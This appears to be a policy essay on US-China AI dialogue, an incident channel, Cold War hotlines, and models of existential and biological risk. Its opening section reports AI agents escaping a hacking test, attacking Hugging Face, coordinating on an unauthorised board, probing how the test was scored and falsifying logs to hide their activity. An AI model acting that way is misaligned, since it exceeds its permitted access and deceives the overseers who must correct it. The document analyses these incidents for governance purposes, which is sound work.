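Several of the incidents that gave these talks something specific to discuss involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for example by running programs and visiting websites. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and believed it had isolated them. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They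 seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's own report, the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, it would have faced a coordinated attack from an American company's systems. Washington couldn't have explained it until a week after it ended, because the company itself didn't know.

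In June, an OpenAI model had also entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics during internal training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests.

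The US and China were already discussing AI before these incidents became public. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. His main concern then was the sudden jump in ability of models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

### The September agreement

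American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks, during the eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Including AI in the trade talks gives the AI dialogue senior leaders and a regular timetable, but it could end if the trade talks collapse.

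Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another meeting by November. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that the announcement left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other.

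China's Foreign Ministry called the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Reuters, the White House said both leaders had chosen "super intelligence" as the name for the technology, while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. If the channel covers "SI incidents", officials need to know whether the term applies to any AI system or only the most advanced ones.

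The governments also disagree about where the talks fit into the wider effort to govern AI. Asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for the world, a Chinese spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump opposes global regulation of AI.

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue so far. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said the two sides were setting up a direct line for serious incidents. China's public summary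 didn't list testing or human command as topics, according to EconoTimes.

### What came of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to China's account, they promised more cooperation on AI. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared.

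The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The scope is also unclear, because Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own targets, while the second would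 allow one in an offensive that an officer had ordered. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published results by the end of the month, and it isn't clear from public reports whether the meeting took place.

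| Commitment | What exists on paper | What was operating by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | announcements by both governments | one session in September; a second reported for 27 November |
| Incident channel | an agreement to create it | no announced opening, staff or threshold |
| Human control of military AI | a general statement by Xi; Bessent's spoken account | no agreed definition or monitoring |
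| Joint guardrails | Trump's spoken announcement | nothing public |

### What a working channel needs

A government can pass on a warning only if its companies tell it what has happened. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each country would first need a system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

Existing American rules only partly meet this need. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Under the 15-day limit, a report on the Hugging Face attack could have arrived as late as 4 August, 24 days after the attack began. China's cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, but those rules are written mainly for the organisation whose network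 is affected. A developer whose agent has broken into somebody else's network may not notice anything wrong.

The two governments also need a common threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests notifying the other side when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. If the targets had been in China, both the Hugging Face and the Medicare intrusions would have met Triolo's threshold, but perhaps neither would have met Chan's. A low threshold gives more warning but could produce more messages than officials can handle, while a high one might exclude the early, puzzling intrusions that a government is most likely to misread.

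Open-weight models also make the channel harder to use, since Bessent described it as a way for countries to report incidents involving their own models. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank, the Chinese developer may never learn of it. The Chinese government could then have nothing to report, even if the US government blames a Chinese model for the attack.

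Someone also has to answer the messages. Triolo thinks technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. One obvious American candidate, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip restrictions that China most resents. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly. The staff would therefore need authority to alert senior officials at any hour without clearing the message through several departments.

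The warning must contain enough detail to be useful without giving away secrets. A victim needs to know which addresses the agents used, what they changed and whether they have stopped. It doesn't need the model's weights or a full explanation of how the model escaped, which could help the other side's hackers. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

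The recipient must also have some reason to believe the warning. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that an intrusion is deliberate, and then the United States says it was an accident. If the United States would say this after 90% of accidents and 30% of deliberate attacks, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to 25%. If it would say this after every deliberate attack, the chance rises slightly, to about 53%, and China would have no reason to be reassured. Evidence that the recipient can check would help, such as logs that match those on its own machines.

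A government may believe a warning and still not know how to respond. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack a common understanding of how to respond to a warning, so either could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. They could reduce this danger by practising with invented incidents, which would also show whether the right people could reach each other in the middle of the night.

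### Hotlines that worked and hotlines that didn't

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. It carried written text instead of speech, so translators could work carefully. Operators staffed it day and night and sent test messages every hour.

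On 8 June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the ship, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the aircraft were joining the war. A message about a runaway AI agent would serve a similar purpose, but the government sending it might not know what the agent was doing.

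The 1963 agreement set up a working hotline but did not oblige either side to report anything. A separate agreement in 1971, probably the closest model for an AI channel, added that duty and a rough threshold for when it applied. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of nuclear war.

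The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with more frequent dangers. American and Soviet ships had been following and sometimes hitting each other, and their crews pointed guns at each other in mock attacks. The agreement banned mock attacks, set out signals for manoeuvres and had naval officers meet every year to review complaints. The officers kept meeting after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. The agreement worked partly because it did not require either navy to shrink or reveal how its weapons worked. The two navies also had many small incidents to learn from, as the United States and China now have with AI agents.

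The record between Washington and Beijing is much worse. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and Chinese officials didn't answer American calls for hours, although a hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998. The two defence ministries agreed on another in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that one such line had "rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused a call from the American defence secretary.

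Chinese officials have sometimes had a reason not to answer crisis lines. They object to American military patrols near China and have argued that the lines encourage these patrols by making them seem safer. This objection should apply less to an accident with an AI agent, because neither government wants its companies' models breaking into foreign networks. It would apply more if Beijing suspected that Washington was calling deliberate hacking an accident. Regular test messages would show that someone was at the other end, but couldn't ensure an answer during a political quarrel.

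### What the talks left out

Neither government has offered to slow AI development. When asked how cooperation fits with the race, Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". In its public statements, China calls for safety and human control but doesn't propose slower progress. In the terms used by Roussel and colleagues, the channel might prevent one accident from starting a conflict, but it does not stop the two states from racing.

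The dispute over chips worsened the same week, when the US Commerce Department announced its tighter rule on renting chips abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

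According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says Chinese firms have ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington still lets them buy, because China is trying to develop its own. He also argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. This view makes the channel more useful, since there will be more attacks to explain, but it also makes Chinese explanations harder to believe.

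Accusations of copying also continue. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. The US Treasury, whose secretary leads the talks on AI safety, has since imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and investors over alleged theft of trade secrets. China says these sanctions have no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

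Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, wants the dialogue to move on to what developers must do before releasing a system. Such rules could prevent some incidents, whereas the channel only limits the damage afterwards. But the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so rules that applied only at release would have come too late. The talks would also have to cover how developers isolate models still in training or testing.

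### Companies and the United Nations

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could help establish the facts after an accident if the company gave it access to the evidence.

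Earlier that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment and agreed that the industry should pace itself. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, according to ETV Bharat.

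The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models after its agents probed American government websites, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI gave something up by making these decisions, so they are stronger evidence of concern than a signature. But OpenAI can resume whenever it considers its safeguards good enough, and its pause doesn't bind its competitors.

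In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might not keep control of a far more capable superintelligence. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The White House shows no sign of agreeing. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and said his government opposed anything that would "stifle" it.

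The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence each year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. The assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and both leave out military AI.

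The scientific panel could still give governments a common account of the dangers from a source other than Washington or Beijing. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China supports a central role for the UN, while the United States prefers to deal with China directly. Their bilateral dialogue is more useful than its few results suggest, because it is one of the few places where both governments are willing to discuss the risks of their most advanced models.

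### Near the limit, or a base for more?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to make concessions. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that the Shenzhen summit would not change Washington's basic choice to compete with China.

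Others expect little progress soon but think small steps could lead to larger ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risks the "low-hanging fruit". Each side would explain what it fears and what it can do at home to reduce the danger. Sisson also expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. McGuire partly agrees, since he thinks talks could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

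The Cold War offers some support for the second view. The superpowers set up the hotline in 1963, agreed to report nuclear accidents in 1971, and signed the naval agreement and the first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. But the hotline didn't necessarily cause the later agreements. By 1972 both superpowers had large nuclear forces that could survive an attack, and neither expected to win the arms race soon. American and Chinese leaders may still hope to win the AI race. The eight years between the hotline and the accident agreement would also be a very long time in AI, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out only 29 months apart.

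A working incident channel would require much less trust than a limit on AI development. The two governments could agree on a threshold, name the offices and begin sending test messages without giving up any computing power or revealing how their models work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia. If the truce ends before the channel has its own staff and procedures, a trade dispute could stop it from ever opening.

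## Adding up the lower and the higher risks

A working incident channel between Washington and Beijing might make accidental war slightly less likely in the same years that AI makes biological weapons easier to build. Whether people end up safer depends on how much each risk changes and how long it lasts, because faster progress can end one danger early and bring on another before anyone is ready.

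### Years of exposure and single leaps

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risk, which builds up the longer people stay in a condition, from transition risk, which they face once when moving to a new condition. Nuclear war is a state risk for as long as rivals keep missiles ready to launch, so twenty years of standoff are roughly twice as dangerous as ten. Switching on the first superintelligent system is a transition risk, and its size depends mainly on how well the builders have prepared.

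Building superintelligence sooner shortens exposure to state risks but can leave less time to prepare for the transition. Suppose the world faces a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year as it is, and a 10% chance if someone builds superintelligence now. Suppose also that a superintelligence that works as intended would end the yearly risk. Waiting ten years carries a risk of about 1%, so it is worthwhile if the extra preparation cuts the 10% to below about 9.1%. If rivals are so hostile that the yearly risk is 1%, the same wait raises that risk to almost 10%, and preparation would have to cut the transition risk to below 0.5%.

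That seems to favour speed when coordination is poor, provided superintelligence ends the standoff, which it may not do with several rival holders. If the yearly danger continues afterwards, reaching superintelligence sooner avoids none of it, and waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the transition risk at all.

Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk from AI itself. *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of an online reading group, raises a speculative objection known as the Great Filter. Nobody has seen an alien civilisation, perhaps because most destroy themselves before building anything visible from a distance.

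### When faster growth lowers the total

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies similar reasoning to technology as a whole. It starts with a hazard rate, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, that depends only on how advanced technology is. The probability that humanity never suffers one is e⁻ˣ, where X is the hazard added up over all future years. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology, which makes X smaller, provided that very advanced technology is eventually safe. If it isn't, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed.

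To explain why the danger might ever fall, they add a government that can give up consumption for safety. Technology at level *A* makes an amount *A* of consumption possible, and society actually consumes a share *x* of it. The hazard rate is

δ = *c* × *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ,

where *c* is a constant, α is how strongly technology raises the danger and β is how strongly sacrifice lowers it. As people get richer, an extra purchase is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so a government that weighs the two will spend a growing share on safety. The danger rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

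Lasting survival is possible in this model only if β exceeds α and γ exceeds 1. If β exceeds α, a society that held its consumption steady and put every gain from progress into safety would become safer. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal.

In the worked example, γ is 1.5, a central estimate from economics. The yearly danger is 0.1% today, grows by 2% a year for about another 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of lasting survival is then about 65%. A sudden leap that brought technology forward by ten years would skip a decade of danger and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

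The example depends heavily on the government's willingness to give up consumption for safety. If nobody ever did so, the danger would keep growing by 2% a year, and the chance of catastrophe would be 27% within a century and 93% within two. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the first draft, doubts that wealth alone would produce this willingness. States may keep funding dangerous technology, however rich they become, because they fear conquest. The government in the model has no rivals, so it has no reason to fear conquest.

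Speed also helps less when the danger comes from developing new technologies, not from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard rise with the pace of development raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the pace halves the number of years development takes but multiplies the hazard in each year by 2 to the power ζ.

| ζ | Effect on total risk of doubling the pace |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls by 29% |
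| 1 | no change |
| 1.5 | rises by 41% |

An AI race probably belongs in the last row, since researchers with half as long to study each generation of models are likely to miss more of its faults. If a government tightened safety in response, speed could help at higher values of ζ, up to 5 with the numbers in the worked example. But this applies only after the government starts paying for safety, around 2050 in the example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their formula makes speed look better than it is, because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Wastewater monitoring can do that, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

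Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Risky technologies already exist, so stopping growth would leave people exposed to them. But this argument is about all technologies advancing together, and a race to AGI would speed up AI much more than progress on hospitals or treaties. The earlier 2024 version of the paper includes a case in which technology alone accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and the chance of survival falls to zero.

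### Breaking even on one danger

For a single danger such as biological attack, the sum is

expected harm = capable actors × chance each tries × chance of success × severity.

Suppose 100,000 people are able to attempt an attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. If 4% of attempts succeed and each success kills a million people, the expected harm is 4,000 deaths a year. If AI doubles the number of capable people and raises the success rate to 10%, the expected harm rises to 20,000 deaths a year, five times as much.

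Now suppose AI multiplies successful attacks by *k* while better defences cut the severity of each by a fraction *d*. The harm changes by a factor of *k*(1 − *d*), so people are safer only if

*d* > 1 − 1/*k*.

For total harm to fall, defences must cut the average severity of attacks by more than 50% if attacks double, 80% if they increase fivefold and 90% if they increase tenfold. If infections double every five days, and deaths rise in step with the number infected when the response begins, about 12 extra days of warning would cut deaths by 80%. The American sewage network CASPER has already gained about that much time by speeding up its laboratory work. Earlier warning doesn't help where nobody takes samples or health workers can't act on the results.

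Defences against attacks also work against natural epidemics, which AI doesn't make more frequent. If natural epidemics initially caused half of the expected harm, a fivefold increase in attacks would triple the total. Defences would then have to cut severity by 67% to return the total to its initial level, instead of the 80% needed if attacks caused all the harm.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives yearly pandemic risks from a forecasting tournament and compares the years to 2030 with the two decades after. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to rise by 0.02 percentage points and that of a natural one to fall by 0.01. The 14 biosecurity experts expected rises of 0.17 and 0.07 points. Both groups therefore expected the total risk to rise, the experts by far more. Williams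 found in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the two groups nearly agreed about catastrophes from natural pathogens, so they disagree mainly about those that people cause.

### When there are more actors

If each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1% a year, the yearly chance is 5% for five actors and 39% for fifty.

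Real actors' failures often have a common cause. Suppose ten companies each have a 1% yearly chance that their safeguards fail. If the failures are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one company fails, and when there is a failure, it usually involves only one company. If all ten companies use the same faulty filter, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases. The shared fault is worse if ten failures at once do more than ten times the harm of one, which seems likely for epidemics that fill the same hospitals.

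Rivalry can also raise *p* itself, because extra competitors usually make the winner less careful in the race models. If carelessness raises *p* from 1% to 2% for each of five rivals, the combined risk is nearly 10%.

Holders also differ in how dangerous they are, and a few may account for most of the risk. If 49 holders each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and one reckless holder has a 20% chance, the combined risk is 24%, compared with 5% without the reckless holder. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot keep a reckless actor from using the model.

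### What forecasters expect

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

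Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the narrower risk of an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. He multiplied the number of capable people, their rates of trying and succeeding, and the likely deaths, much as in the formula above. In his AI scenario, an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI could also help them plan an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work and gave their own estimates.

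The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no detectable help with the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the break-even rule to each pair of estimates.

| Who estimated | What AI can do | Yearly risk without it | Yearly risk with it | Cut in severity needed to break even |
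|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | match top virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | let half of non-experts make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 76% |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters | make novices five times as successful in a trial | 0.3% | 0.7% | 57% |
| Righetti | coach graduates in the laboratory and in planning | 0.15% | 1.0% | 85% |
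| Righetti's reviewers | the same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 83% |

Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would slightly more than double the risk. That fits the formula, because an attacker also needs a motive and has to succeed outside the laboratory.

In the influenza case, the experts lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% on the assumption that AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get around safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This 68% cut is close to breaking even. The study also covered a requirement to keep the weights of leading models private.

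These safeguards are not all in place, so the 0.4% doesn't apply to the present. Chinese developers still publish the weights of most of their best models, and American screening rules don't cover private buyers. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes requiring screening of all orders in the United States, then using treaties to extend such safeguards abroad.

The forecasts are fragile. Most participants in the 2025 study didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the danger had already increased fivefold. But the laboratory trial gave them some reason to decide instead that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

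After seeing the trial's results, 65 of Parry and colleagues' forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates of the chance of a major outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts of the trial's results.

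The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that even the baseline is uncertain because groups of experts disagree. Experience won't settle the matter soon either, since an event with a 0.3% yearly chance happens about once in 330 years.

The total risk depends mostly on the rarest dangers, such as losing control of superintelligence, and there is the least evidence about those. Righetti's scenario implies about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, while an increase of only 0.01 percentage points in the yearly chance of human extinction would imply about 800,000.

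### Whether attack or defence gains more

If AI strengthens attackers and defenders equally, which side benefits depends on how much each was already investing. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled ground invasions and attacks on software. In both cases, when the two sides invested more, the attacker benefited if investment was low and the defender benefited if it was high.

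Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on the same effect in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find each one. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Chance the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

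Similarly, in an invasion, small armies leave gaps in the front that an attacker can slip through, while a large enough army can cover all of it.

Biology may favour attackers for longer than software does. A company can send a fix to a billion computers overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Attackers and defenders also rarely invest equally. A government, for example, can spend far more than a terrorist.

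In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) doubts that AI will shift the balance between offense and defense much, partly because death rates in conflict show no clear trend over centuries of new weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, make an attack on a city almost impossible to stop, yet fear of them may have prevented wars.

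A partial shift towards defence could leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage. A moderate advantage for attack is the worst case for them, because they pay for large armies and still sometimes fight large wars. A strong advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less costly.

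### Which tools arrive first, and who has them

The order in which technologies arrive can change the total harm even if their effects are fixed. Suppose one technology increases attacks fivefold and another cuts the severity of each attack by 80%. Once both exist, their effects cancel out. If the dangerous one arrives three years before the defence, people suffer an extra 12 years' worth of harm at the original rate. If the defence arrives three years earlier, they avoid 2.4 years' worth.

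*Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, proposes changing this order deliberately. Governments and other funders would speed up technologies that reduce risks from other technologies, or that could safely replace them, and might delay the dangerous ones. This requires predicting what a technology will do and influencing when it arrives, both of which the paper finds "sometimes viable". Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding or slowing all research.

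Defences must also reach enough people. If they cut deaths by 90% in countries with 60% of the world's population and do nothing elsewhere, the average cut worldwide is 54%. A fivefold increase in attacks would then leave the world with 2.3 times the original harm. The same defences would have to cover 89% of the world's population to keep harm at its original level.

Rivals acting separately will tend to build too few such defences. Suppose a monitoring network costs 3 and brings benefits worth 1 to each of five countries. The benefits total 5, but no country would pay 3 by itself to gain 1. Countries can most easily share defences that don't threaten anyone, such as virus sequences and software repairs. A missile defence protects one country by weakening another's deterrent, so it isn't a gain for everyone.

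### Steering under competition

The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that people couldn't separate technology's useful side from its dangerous one, and would have to rely on patience and good judgement. Competition strengthens his argument, because a company that delays a dangerous capability may only lose the market to a rival, and a state that delays one may fear for its security.

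Steering science doesn't have to slow it down, though, since funders can redirect research effort. This argument is strongest for defensive work. A country doesn't need its rivals' agreement to develop a better vaccine, because it benefits even if they do nothing. Holding back dangerous research is harder because it usually works only if rivals hold back too.

Sandbrink and colleagues cite low-emission technologies as a precedent. Fierce rivals have all bought solar panels since subsidies and mass production made them cheap. Global emissions still rose for years while the panels got cheaper, so a good substitute doesn't remove a danger quickly.

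AI is harder to steer than solar power, because the same model can help both a vaccine designer and an attacker. A developer can still give defenders access first. Their head start lasts the few months until open-weight models catch up, which is long enough to fix security flaws in a web browser but not to test and manufacture a new vaccine.
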